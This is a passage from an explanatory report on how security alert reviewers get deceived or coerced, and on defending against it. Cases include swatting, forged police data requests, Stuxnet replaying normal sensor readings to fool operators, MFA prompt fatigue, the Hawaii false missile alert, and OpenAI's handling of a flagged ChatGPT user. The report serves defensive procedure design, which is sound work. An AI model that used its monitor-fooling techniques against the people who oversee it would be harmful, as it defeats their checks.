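If the reviewer cannot decide by the deadline, the default is to end the session, require a new sign-in with a code sent to the owner's phone, and hand the alert to a named colleague, who tries again to reach the owner.

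If the login record or the detector is unavailable, the reviewer should report "no reading" and use the default rather than guess or make up a rule for that case.

The reviewer may depart from these steps to escalate any alert, giving the reason in one sentence. Only the senior analyst may dismiss an alert that these steps would escalate.

When a reviewer dismisses an alert, they directly tell everyone who received it or was asked to act on it, including the owner and any police or guards, and ask each to confirm. The alert stays open until everyone has confirmed.

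The record, kept for 12 months, contains the alert and the detector's version; the evidence for each answer, with its source and time; the decision and who made it; any departure from the procedure and the reason; and who heard the outcome and when they confirmed it.

**Revision:** a named person reviews the procedure every three months, and immediately after any missed theft. Reviewers can propose changes at any time.

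## When someone is deceiving the reviewer

Under the model procedure, the reviewer phones the account's owner on a number that the organisation held before the alert. The choice of number makes no difference if the detector has made a mistake, but it matters if a thief has entered the account and replaced the owner's number with his own. Unlike a faulty detector, a deceiver can learn what the reviewer checks and prepare for it.

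Some deceivers forge an alert so that the reviewer will act on it. Others want the reviewer to dismiss a genuine alert, so they supply an innocent explanation or make everything look normal. Still others trigger so many alerts that the reviewer stops taking them seriously. Moving the escalation threshold cannot defend against all of these, because a reviewer who escalates readily is hard to reassure falsely but easy to fool with a forgery, and the reverse is true of one who wants strong evidence.

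Many of the documented cases start with a message from a person rather than an automated alert, but the recipient has the same decision to make.

### Hoax emergency calls

The FBI's *Threat Actors Use "Swatting" to Target Victims Nationwide* (2025) defines swatting as making hoax reports to emergency services, typically of an immediate threat to life. The caller wants armed police sent to someone else's address. In February 2025, a federal court sentenced Alan Filion, an 18-year-old from California, to four years in prison for swatting. Filion made at least 375 hoax calls between August 2022 and January 2024, about five a week, according to Baker's *Swatting and False Emergency Calls*. He sent police to schools, places of worship, homes and government buildings, and disguised his identity with synthesised voices and false caller numbers.

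APCO International, an association of emergency-communications staff, says swatting began as a prank but is now coordinated and uses technology. Each call takes officers away from real emergencies. The FBI lists hospitals and public transport centres among the targets in an August 2026 update to its warning.

Guidance from CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns emergency call-takers that they may not recognise a hoax at first. It advises them to note inconsistencies and ask further questions, because a hoaxer's story may change or escalate during the call. Frightened witnesses may also contradict themselves, so inconsistency alone is weak evidence. Answers that the call-taker can check are more useful. For example, if someone reports a shooting in a crowded school, the absence of other calls is evidence against the report, and that evidence becomes stronger as time passes.

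The call-taker can seldom wait for that evidence. Even a shooting report that is 90% likely to be a hoax justifies sending officers, given the harm that could result from ignoring a real one. But the doubt should affect what the officers do when they arrive. They will approach a house differently if they know the report came from one unidentified caller and that a colleague is trying to phone the people inside.

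### Forged requests for customer data

American police normally need a warrant or subpoena to get a customer's data from a technology company. Krebs on Security (2022), a news site about computer crime, explains that companies typically grant such requests if the documents are in order and the email appears to come from a real police domain. When someone's life is in danger, police can instead send an emergency data request, which skips most of the review and doesn't need court approval.

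Impostors have exploited this route. The technology news site 404 Media reports that the phone company Verizon gave a victim's address and phone logs to an alleged stalker who posed as a police officer and wrote from ProtonMail, an email service open to anyone. He then threatened the victim and, armed with a knife, drove to where he thought the victim lived.

Verizon's staff could have caught that forgery by looking at the email address. The same check is becoming less reliable elsewhere because criminals now sell access to hacked police and government accounts. Krebs on Security (2024) found such offers on several crime forums. Suppose that 99% of genuine requests and 5% of forged ones come from an official address. An official address then has a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of the request being genuine. If hacked accounts become so cheap that 60% of forged requests come from one,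 the ratio for the same check drops to 1.65.

Names and case numbers have the same weakness. TechSpot, summarizing a *Wired* investigation, reports that the internet provider Charter released a customer's details to a fake officer in 2025. The hackers used the names of real officers, so looking up a name would only have confirmed that such an officer existed.

Companies do refuse some forged requests. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) describes one sent to PayPal about a supposed child-trafficking investigation, with a case number and a legal code. PayPal refused it, but the FBI does not explain how PayPal recognized the forgery. According to Krebs on Security, one seller of forged requests warns buyers that some will fail and offers refunds. This suggests that companies catch some forgeries, but it does not show what share.

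### False reassurance and repeated prompts

Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, used false readings to deceive the plant's operators. Ralph Langner, a German security consultant who analysed it, found that an early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it tampered with the centrifuges' valves. The operators' screens would have shown the plant running normally. Because the readings came through equipment that the program had taken over, the operators needed a gauge that did not rely on that equipment. Nobody publicly identified Stuxnet until June 2010, when a Belarusian security company found a later version on a customer's computer, and the damage done by the earlier version remains uncertain.

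The ride-hailing company Uber suffered a simpler attack in September 2022. An attacker who had a contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. According to Uber, these requests blocked the attacker at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one, and the attacker reached several internal systems. By his own account, the attacker also gave the contractor false reassurance by posing as a member of Uber's IT staff.

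Every one of those prompts was a genuine alert, because someone was trying to break in. The repetition worked partly because each prompt gave the contractor another chance to make a mistake. If a person wrongly approves 1 prompt in 100, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting in within 100 prompts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), even if the person never grows tired or annoyed. Locking the account after three unanswered or refused prompts would reduce this to 3%. Some systems also make the user type a number from the login screen, which a person who isn't logging in can't see.

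People tend to respond less to a detector that is often wrong, so an attacker can set off a sensor repeatedly until the guards ignore it. The remedy is to investigate why one sensor is producing a burst of alarms and to leave it on, since switching it off would give the attacker what he wanted.

### How well people recognise lies

A reviewer who speaks to the person behind a request may not be able to tell whether that person is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 research reports on 24,483 people who judged statements by strangers. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements lasting just under a minute, half of them lies. On average, people classified 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47.6% of the lies and 61.3% of the truths. Their average sensitivity (*d′*) was 0.24, compared with 1.2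 to 1.4 for the volunteers who judged login alerts.

In 20 comparisons that Bond and DePaulo found, experts such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists were no more accurate than other people who judged the same statements. Seeing the speaker did not help much either. People were right 50.5% of the time from video without sound, 53.0% from sound alone and 54.0% from both, and did about as well with a written transcript as with sound. Replacing phone calls with video calls is therefore unlikely to help staff catch many more liars.

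People talking directly with a speaker judged 65% of statements to be true, compared with 56% for outside observers. A reviewer on the phone is in the same position as the more trusting group. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed also looked less honest on silent video, whether or not they were lying. This effect could count against a parent begging for help with a real kidnapping, who has a very strong motive to be believed.

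Two common explanations for these results are that people look for the wrong signs and that liars show too few signs to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). They concluded that increasing the differences between how liars and truthful people behave would help more than teaching lie-catchers which signs to look for. Asking for a fact that only the real person would know is one way to create such a difference.

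The experiments differ from a reviewer's work in two ways. First, almost all of them used equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the implications of that choice. Bond and DePaulo estimate that people would be right about 60% of the time if almost everyone told the truth, but only because they tend to believe what they hear. They would still miss about half of the lies. Second, the experiments gave people no time to investigate. Outside the laboratory, people who uncover a lie usually do so days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence or a third party.

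### What a verdict of "lying" is worth

At these rates, a reviewer would call 47.6% of liars and 38.7% of truthful people liars. The likelihood ratio is 1.23, so by Bayes' rule a verdict of "lying" multiplies the odds that someone is lying by 1.23. The table applies this to a data request with a 1% chance of being forged and compares it with a phone call to the police department. It assumes the department would disown 95% of forged requests and mistakenly disown 1% of genuine ones.

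| Finding | Likelihood ratio for forgery | Chance of forgery, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The requester seems to be lying | 1.23 | 1.2% |
| The requester seems truthful | 0.86 | 0.9% |
| The department disowns the request | 95 | 49% |
| The department confirms the request | 0.05 | 0.05% |

If 10 requests in 1,000 are forged, a reviewer who refused everyone who seemed to be lying would stop about 5 forgeries and turn away about 383 genuine requests. Adding listeners would not solve this problem. It would take more than 20 independent judgments of "lying" to raise the probability of forgery from 1% to 50%, and people who hear the same nervous voice do not judge independently.

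Recognising a familiar voice used to be better evidence than judging a stranger's honesty, but it is less reliable now that software can imitate voices. In June 2025, U.S. Courts' *FBI Public Service Announcement* (2025) passed on a warning that people were impersonating senior American officials in text and AI-generated voice messages, and advised recipients not to assume that such messages were legitimate. A reviewer therefore has to authenticate people by something other than how they sound or behave.

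### Calling back and agreeing on a code word

The most widely useful check is to end the conversation and call the person or organisation on a number the reviewer already has. A forger can choose the address, telephone number and signature in a message, but usually doesn't control the police department's switchboard. The FBI recommends that companies with doubts about a request contact both the sender and the authority that supposedly issued it. Contacting the authority is the stronger check, because if a criminal has taken over an officer's email account, a reply to the sender goes to the criminal.

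Calling back fails if the deceiver has changed the stored number or taken over the phone line. An organisation can make the first of these harder by not relying on contact details changed in the past few days. The person who answers must also be able to confirm the particular request. A desk officer who confirms only that Detective Smith works there has not confirmed that Smith made the request.

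A code word avoids the need for a second call. Two parties agree on it in advance, and whoever makes an unusual request has to give it. In December 2024, the FBI advised families to choose a secret word because criminals can copy a relative's voice. Anyone who has overheard the word can use it, and a genuine speaker may be giving it under threat. Some organisations agree on a second word to signal that the speaker is being threatened.

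People also forget code words, particularly in a crisis, so the procedure needs another way to confirm who they are. Impostors will then claim to have forgotten the word. If the alternative is asking for a date of birth, which an impostor can look up, the code word adds no protection. The alternative has to be about as hard to defeat as the code word, which usually means calling the person back.

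The case for these checks rests mostly on logic. The FBI gives no figure for how many forgeries a call to the issuing authority stops. The 25–40% reductions in burglar alarm calls after a second phone call do not measure protection against deception, because most false burglar alarms are accidents and nobody involved is trying to defeat the check.

### Delay, and the claim that there is no time

A required delay gives evidence time to appear. For example, an organisation that receives a request to change an account's phone number can notify the old number and wait a day for the owner to object. But an owner who really has lost their phone cannot use the account during that day.

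In an emergency, even a short delay can be too expensive. Let *q* be the probability that a request is forged, *s* the share of forgeries that the check exposes, *D* the harm from giving data to an impostor and *L* the harm from delaying a genuine request. The check is worthwhile if

*q* × *s* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

If 1% of requests are forged and the check exposes 90% of them, releasing data to an impostor must be at least 110 times as harmful as the delay for the check to be worthwhile. If 10% are forged, it need be only 10 times as harmful. A five-minute call before handing over someone's home address will often be justified even at the 1% rate. But an impostor will describe an emergency in which the same delay may not be justified, such as police needing the location of a kidnapped child's phone.

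The FBI warns that criminals use urgency to "shortcut the necessary analysis". In December 2023, for example, they sent companies a fake request and claimed that someone would suffer greatly or die unless the company provided the information immediately. Genuine emergency requests contain similar claims, so the claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It increases *L* without making the request any more likely to be genuine.

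For this reason, a procedure can forbid staff to skip the check just because the requester says the matter is urgent, and require them to do it faster instead. A company can keep a list of police departments' numbers, have someone on duty at all hours, and retrieve the data while a colleague makes the call. It can also call the department's own dispatch desk on the number it already has and give the data over the phone. This would keep the data from an impostor without delaying a real officer much.

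The rule will still sometimes do harm. A small department may not answer at three in the morning, and a company that releases nothing until the department answers could fail a real victim. The procedure should name a second authority to call, such as a regional dispatch centre, and a senior person who decides if nobody can be reached. Emergency call-takers need a different rule, because they should send help first and keep checking while it is on the way.

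### A forged message on LessWrong

Pressure of this kind worked in LessWrong's Petrov Day exercise. The organisers emailed personal codes to 270 members of the forum (Pace, 2020, *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020*). Anyone who entered a code would take down the site's front page for 24 hours, and the organisers asked everyone not to.

One member, Chris_Leong, then received a message on the site from an account called "petrov_day_admin_account". The sender claimed that Chris_Leong was one of 30 people chosen for a second part of the experiment, and that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within 30 minutes. Chris_Leong entered his code about seven minutes later, and the front page went down. The message had made the safe course, doing nothing, seem dangerous.

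Other members pointed out clues that Chris_Leong could have noticed. The organisers had sent the original instructions under Pace's name, by email as well as on the site. The page for entering codes still carried its warning about destroying LessWrong. The impostor had also written to two real administrators, who would have exposed the message if they had been awake. Chris_Leong had more than 20 minutes in which to ask about it in the public discussion. He considered doing so, but thought he was unlikely to get an answer because few people had commented.

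The incident shows how such a deception works but not how often it would succeed. Chris_Leong regarded the exercise as a game and felt no duty to take it entirely seriously, which would not be true of most people with real responsibilities. The years without a failure also don't establish that the participants were careful. Ruby (2021) reports in *Petrov Day Retrospective* that nobody entered a code in 2021, when LessWrong and a sister forum emailed codes to 100 people each, but only 100 of those 200 opened the email.

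In the comments on *On Destroying the World* (Chris_Leong, 2020), Pace later suggested making people confirm, before they received a code, that they understood the organisers would never ask them to enter it. Under that rule, participants could treat any request to enter the code as fake, without judging how official the message looked. The organisers would have to follow the rule even if they later had a good reason to ask.

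## Threats and pressure on the reviewer, and what a second person adds

A reviewer who is mistaken or deceived reports what they believe, but a coerced reviewer knowingly makes a false report because someone has threatened them or their family. Calling back and looking for independent evidence help reviewers find out what is true, so they don't help a coerced reviewer, who already knows.

Coercion also makes the reviewer's verdict worthless to everyone who relies on it. In the million-session example, a dismissal normally lowers the chance that an alert is genuine from 0.9% to 0.15%. A reviewer under threat dismisses the alert whatever the evidence, so the dismissal should leave the chance at 0.9%. Anyone who knew about the threat would estimate a far higher chance, because few people would threaten a reviewer over a false alarm. But a coerced dismissal looks the same in the records as an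 honest one.

### Duress signals

A duress signal lets someone report a threat while appearing to obey it. Douglas County's *Burglar Alarm Ordinance* defines a duress alarm as a silent signal that a user sends by entering a designated code, to show that someone is forcing them to turn the system off. FARA's *Model Alarm Ordinance* (2024), a template for local laws, describes a common version called "one plus", in which the user adds one to the last digit of the normal code, so 1234 becomes 1235. The robber sees the alarm switch off, while the monitoring centre receives the signal and can send the police.

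The whole sequence has to look like ordinary compliance, because a robber who notices a difference may hurt the person who caused it. The keypad must show the same display, make the same sound and take the same time as usual. The response must stay hidden too, because a police siren would give the signal away, and a phone call asking whether everything is all right might do the same.

For a security analyst, the equivalent would be a second dismiss option that closes the alert on the analyst's screen and silently opens a case in another office. If the attacker can see whether the stolen account still works, the other office cannot lock the account at once without exposing the analyst, so it may have to let the theft continue until the analyst is safe.

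Accidental use makes a duress signal weaker evidence of a threat. The *Alarm Tip Sheet* from Hamilton Police in Canada warns that users often mix up the digits of their password and send a duress signal without knowing that their system has the feature. The signal is silent, so they don't notice the mistake or cancel the signal. Suppose 10,000 customers each enter a code twice a day, or 7.3 million times a year, and one customer a year uses the duress code under threat. If people enter the duress code by accident once in 100,000 entries, by typing the last digit one too high, the centre receives 73 accidental signals for each genuine one, and a signal has a 1.4% chance of being genuine. With a code that people enter by accident only once in 10 million entries, the chance would be 58%. Hamilton Police advise the few users who need a duress signal to have a dedicated code instead of reversing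 the last two digits of their normal code.

A dedicated code is harder to remember at gunpoint, and nobody seems to know how many threatened people manage to use one. The FTC (2010), the American consumer-protection agency, studied emergency PINs and alarm buttons for cash machines on Congress's orders. It found only anecdotal evidence about their effect on crime, which did not allow a definite conclusion, and no formal estimate of their cost.

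### Orders from a superior

Pressure from someone in authority is milder than a threat, and people may not experience it as pressure. In a 1966 experiment by Hofling and colleagues, a caller posing as a doctor, whom the nurses didn't know, telephoned 22 nurses on hospital wards and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one of them set out to give the drug, which was actually a harmless substitute, before an observer stopped them.

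Nurses can fail such a test for different reasons. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of those who complied had noticed the overdose but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The rest never noticed it because they failed to check, although a confident, urgent order may have made them less likely to do so.

Rank and Jacobson (1977) tried to repeat the result and got nearly the opposite, with only 2 of 18 nurses going ahead. Their caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, which should have made obedience more likely, if anything. But the nurses were familiar with the drug and could talk to colleagues before acting. Both samples were small, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of nurses who obeyed are about 77% to almost 100% in the original and about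 1% to 35% in the repeat. Because Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, their experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the drug from the effect of having someone to ask.

The experiments suggest that alert reviewers are more likely to question a bad order when they understand the evidence themselves and can consult someone. An organisation can also ask the reviewer to record a verdict before a manager gives an opinion. If the manager then wants a different outcome, they can overrule the reviewer under their own name, and the original verdict stays in the record. The manager may well be right to do so, for example because they know of a legitimate reason for the activity. But if the reviewer quietly changes the verdict to please the manager, anyone who later examines the case won't see that the two disagreed.

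### Two ways to combine two verdicts

Adding a second reviewer can reduce missed threats or false escalations, depending on how the organisation combines the verdicts. Suppose each reviewer has a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-escalation rate of 0.10, and they make their mistakes independently.

If the organisation escalates an alert when either reviewer says to, it misses a genuine alert only when both reviewers miss it, which happens for 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%, of genuine alerts. But either reviewer can also escalate a false alarm, so the false-escalation rate rises to 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 19%. If both reviewers must agree, the false-escalation rate falls to 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, but the hit rate also falls, to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%.

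The table applies these rates to the 1,009 daily alerts from the million-session example, and again counts a miss as 99 times as bad as a false escalation. The cost column doesn't include the reviewers' time.

| Rule | Hit rate | False-escalation rate | Escalated per day | Predictive value | Cost per day | Extra reviews per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.85 | 0.10 | 108 | 7.1% | 234 | 0 |
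| Escalate if either says so | 0.98 | 0.19 | 199 | 4.4% | 210 | 901 |
| Escalate only if both say so | 0.72 | 0.01 | 17 | 39% | 257 | 108 |

All three rules do the same harm on average when a miss is about 78 times as harmful as a false escalation. Above that ratio, escalating on either reviewer's verdict does the least harm of the three, and below it, requiring both does. With a suitable rule, two reviewers do less harm than escalating everything or nothing whenever a miss is between about 1.5 and 4,000 times as harmful as a false escalation, compared with 13 to 670 times for one reviewer.

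The extra work of a second review can cancel its benefit. If either reviewer's verdict is enough to escalate an alert, the second reviewer has to read the 901 alerts that the first one dismissed. In the example, this rule saves 24 units a day, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of one review is less than about one-fortieth that of a false escalation. Requiring both verdicts takes far less time, because the second reviewer reads only the 108 alerts that the first one escalated.

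An organisation can also let either analyst send an impossible-travel alert to a senior colleague but require two people to agree before it locks the account.

### When two people make the same mistake

These gains depend on the two people reaching their verdicts separately. Suppose the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict on half of the alerts and judges the other half independently. Requiring both reviewers to favour escalation would then give a false-escalation rate of 0.055 instead of 0.01, and the predictive value of an escalated alert would be 11% instead of 39%. If the second reviewer always repeated the first one's verdict, the organisation would pay for a second person without improving accuracy.

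A second check can fail even when both reviewers are diligent. Two analysts looking at the same display see the same errors in it. Two people in the same room hear each other's remarks, and a reviewer who sees that an experienced colleague has written "obvious theft" will probably read the record with theft in mind. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024), an article by the human-error consultancy Human Reliability, questions the assumption that two checks are always better than one.

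An organisation can save the second reviewer's time by sending them only the alerts that the first reviewer escalated, but they then know the first reviewer's verdict, which makes it harder to judge the alerts independently. Mixing in some dismissed alerts hides the verdict but gives the second reviewer more to read.

People may also relax when they know that someone else is checking. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey studied this with 36 participants, who did three tasks modelled on work in a chemical plant's control room. One task was to monitor and cross-check a highly reliable automated process, and participants either had sole responsibility for it or shared it with a partner. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two further experiments on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the work. They compared people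 who checked an automated system alone with people who had a teammate.

Even a moderate loss of effort can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If working in a pair lowered each reviewer's hit rate from 0.85 to 0.61, escalating every alert that either of them judged genuine would catch only 85% of genuine alerts, the same as one careful person working alone. Alert reviewers may relax less than people watching a machine that rarely fails, because a detector has already flagged something odd in every case they see. But when 99 alerts in 100 are false, a reviewer can easily assume that a colleague will catch the genuine one.

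The EU AI Act requires a second person to check matches from remote biometric identification, which compares people with a database from a distance, for instance by scanning the faces in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

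Requiring both people to agree is appropriate when the main danger is that police stop or arrest the wrong person. The article's requirement that they work "separately" is essential, but it does not require them to use different evidence. If both compare the same pair of photographs, a close resemblance could mislead them both.

### The Hawaii missile alert of 2018

On 13 January 2018, during an exercise, a warning officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a warning that a ballistic missile was approaching. The message told people to take shelter and stated that this was not a drill. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the first findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that investigated the incident.

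The midnight supervisor had decided to run a surprise drill for the day shift during the shift change, because a real attack would be hard to respond to then. The day supervisor, who thought the drill was for the outgoing staff, was not in place to oversee it. At 8:05 a.m., the midnight supervisor phoned the warning officers, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a missile. He played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". Contrary to the agency's script, the middle came from a live alert and included the words "this is not a drill".

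The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. He picked the live missile alert from a menu that also contained test alerts. The software showed the same prompt it showed for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and he clicked "yes".

His conclusion was reasonable if he heard only what he reported. The agency's checklist reserved "this is not a drill" for a real attack, so the phrase should have been strong evidence of one. Using it in an exercise meant that it no longer distinguished an attack from a drill. The FCC could not fully assess the officer's account because he refused to speak to its investigators, but Wiley noted that the officer had correctly remembered the phrase. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser interview *‘Button pusher’ feels ‘pretty guilty, devastated’ over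 false missile alert*, he said that someone had picked up a phone and interrupted the loudspeaker. This is hard to reconcile with the reports of his colleagues, who heard the word "exercise" in the same room.

State officials had at first blamed a wrong menu selection. The state's investigator, Oliveira (2018), in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, recommended a prompt that names the action, such as "Are you sure you want to send a Real World Ballistic Missile Alert?" That prompt would stop someone who had selected the wrong line, but not someone who believed a missile was coming. The officer told reporters that he had been "100 percent sure", according to AP's *Hawaii Man Says He Was '100 Percent Sure' About Sending Missile Alert*.

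A second person could stop both mistakes. The agency did not require an officer to check with a colleague or get a supervisor's approval before warning the whole state. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one employee thought the threat was real.

A second officer would probably have stopped the live alert, but only if that officer had read the screen. The drill was supposed to end with a test alert, so a colleague who expected one and saw the usual prompt could have approved the live alert without noticing the difference. The FCC therefore had good reason to recommend distinct prompts and separate test software, as well as having two people validate each message.

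Earlier drills gave little assurance that one person was enough. Oliveira counted 26 successful run-throughs of the missile checklist, but that many successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 11%. Oliveira also reported that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and that colleagues did not want him on a two-person team. The officer disputed this account of his record. Either way, the outcome depended on who was on shift, as it may have in Petrov's case.

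Requiring two people to agree can also endanger the public, because a second officer might wrongly refuse to send a warning when a real missile leaves only minutes to take shelter. The procedure therefore needs a rule for disagreement. One officer can call Pacific Command on a number they already have while the other prepares the alert, and the agency must decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. None of the checklist's 20 steps told staff to confirm the message with the command before warning the public, although the command knew there was no missile.

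### The 38 minutes before the correction

The agency recognised its mistake almost at once but took 38 minutes to send a correction to the phones and broadcasts that had carried the alert. The times below are from Wiley's account.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds the alarm, and the staff realise that the alert is live |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that it is false |
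| 8:12 | Staff cancel further transmission |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss a second message |
| 8:30 | They call the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| 8:31 | A manager starts writing the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, television and radio |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from repeating the alert but sent no notice to people who had already received it that it was false. Oliveira reports that the officer who had sent the alert did not respond when told to cancel it, so a colleague took over his mouse. The checklist had no step for a false alert, and nobody had prepared a correction.

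Staff also wrongly believed they had to consult FEMA about the type of message. Once they reached someone there, everyone agreed within 45 seconds. The governor could have spread the news on Twitter earlier, but he did not know his password. Calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's phone lines. Its staff had access to a priority calling service, but none reported using it, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018).

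Some of the agency's planners had already seen that the checklist needed an "all clear" message. Oliveira concluded that the delay would not have happened if the agency had written one in the previous two months. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) similarly found that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay. Afterwards, the agency required two people to validate every test and every real alert, which makes a false alert less likely. It also prepared a correction template, which shortens the panic if a false alert still goes out.

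### The Northern Bank robbery

Two-person control assumes that whatever compromises one person will not also compromise the other. Robbers in Belfast defeated it in December 2004 by coercing both people. According to the Sun Journal, the vault at the Northern Bank's headquarters had "two lots of combinations" so that no single employee could open it. This was probably why the gang targeted two officials.

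On Sunday 19 December, armed men went to the officials' separate homes. At one of them, according to AP's *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*, the men posed as police officers bringing news of a relative's death. They took the families hostage and threatened to kill them if either official refused to help or raised an alarm. Both officials went to work on Monday and delivered the money to the gang, which released them and their families after the robbery. The Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), a body that reported to the British and Irish governments on paramilitary groups, put the loss at about £26.5 million. It concluded that the Provisional IRA was responsible, which the IRA denied.

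Two officials are unlikely to be under threat on the same day only if the threats are unrelated. If 1 official in 1,000 were under threat on a given day, both would be under threat on one day in a million, but robbers who know they need both will threaten both. The second combination didn't stop the robbers, though it did make the crime harder, since the gang had to hold two households, with at least four guards at each by the Sun Journal's account.

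Each official could have silently sent a duress signal from the bank, but a visible police response could have led to the deaths of hostages held elsewhere. Such a signal is useful only if the police can hide their response until they find the families, and only if the official trusts them to do so.

A bank can make threats less useful to robbers by ensuring that nobody they can identify can open the vault alone. A time lock keeps the vault shut until a set hour, even if staff are threatened. The bank can also require approval from someone at another site, chosen at random that day. Robbers would have to find that person before they could threaten them.

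How well a second reviewer protects against coercion depends on the rule for combining the two verdicts. If either reviewer can escalate an alert, someone who wants a genuine alert dismissed has to coerce both. If both must agree to escalate, coercing one is enough. The opposite holds for someone who wants a false alarm escalated, for example to send police to a victim's home. An organisation that fears coerced dismissals should therefore let either reviewer escalate an alert alone, even though this means more false escalations and more work.

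## Deciding whether to report a user flagged by an AI company

In June 2025, staff at OpenAI considered warning Canadian police about a user of ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, and decided against it. Eight months later, the user killed eight people. If press accounts are right that some of the staff wanted to call the police, a rule letting any one reviewer report a user would have led to a warning. The same rule would have led to reports on every other user who worried one reviewer but not the rest, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many there were.

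### From a flagged conversation to a call to the police

The process in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) has three main steps:

1. An automated system flags an account or conversation. OpenAI's tools include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), AI models that reason about what they read, and blocklists.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the alert, send it for closer review or find that the user broke the rules. If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account and may close the same person's other accounts. The user can appeal.
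3. If the case shows signs of serious harm outside the chat, staff investigate further and rate the risk by structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

According to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls that experts on the company's legal team make the judgement calls.

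A reviewer needs different evidence to close an account than to call the police. A conversation can be enough to show that a user broke the rules, and a user who loses an account by mistake can appeal. To call the police, the reviewer has to predict whether the user will attack someone offline, and the user can't appeal a police visit after it has happened.

The company's reviewer is also badly placed to make that prediction. A school's threat assessment team can talk to the student, but the reviewer mostly has the text that set off the alert. The police may have independent evidence, such as earlier visits to the home or a record of guns there. A referral is partly a way to combine the two sets of evidence, but the company has to decide whether to make one after seeing only its own.

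### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In a letter to the Canadian government dated 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that would have met the company's threshold for a referral. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* gives that threshold as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

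The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She later opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack.

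Journalists have reported details that OpenAI's letter omits. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. According to the report, about a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the police. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based partly on material from her chat history, reports that she kept discussing firearms and mass shootings with ChatGPT until February 2026.

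*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not claim first-hand knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part.

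No court has ruled on these allegations. The newspaper report and the lawsuits both say that some staff wanted to alert the police, but both accounts could come from the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If each reviewer had recorded a verdict before hearing a manager's opinion, those records could settle most of the dispute.

### Target, means and timing

O'Leary also wrote in her letter that OpenAI had made the criteria "more flexible" because a user may be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT. This implies that reviewers had previously relied on those three details, although O'Leary does not quote the earlier criteria.

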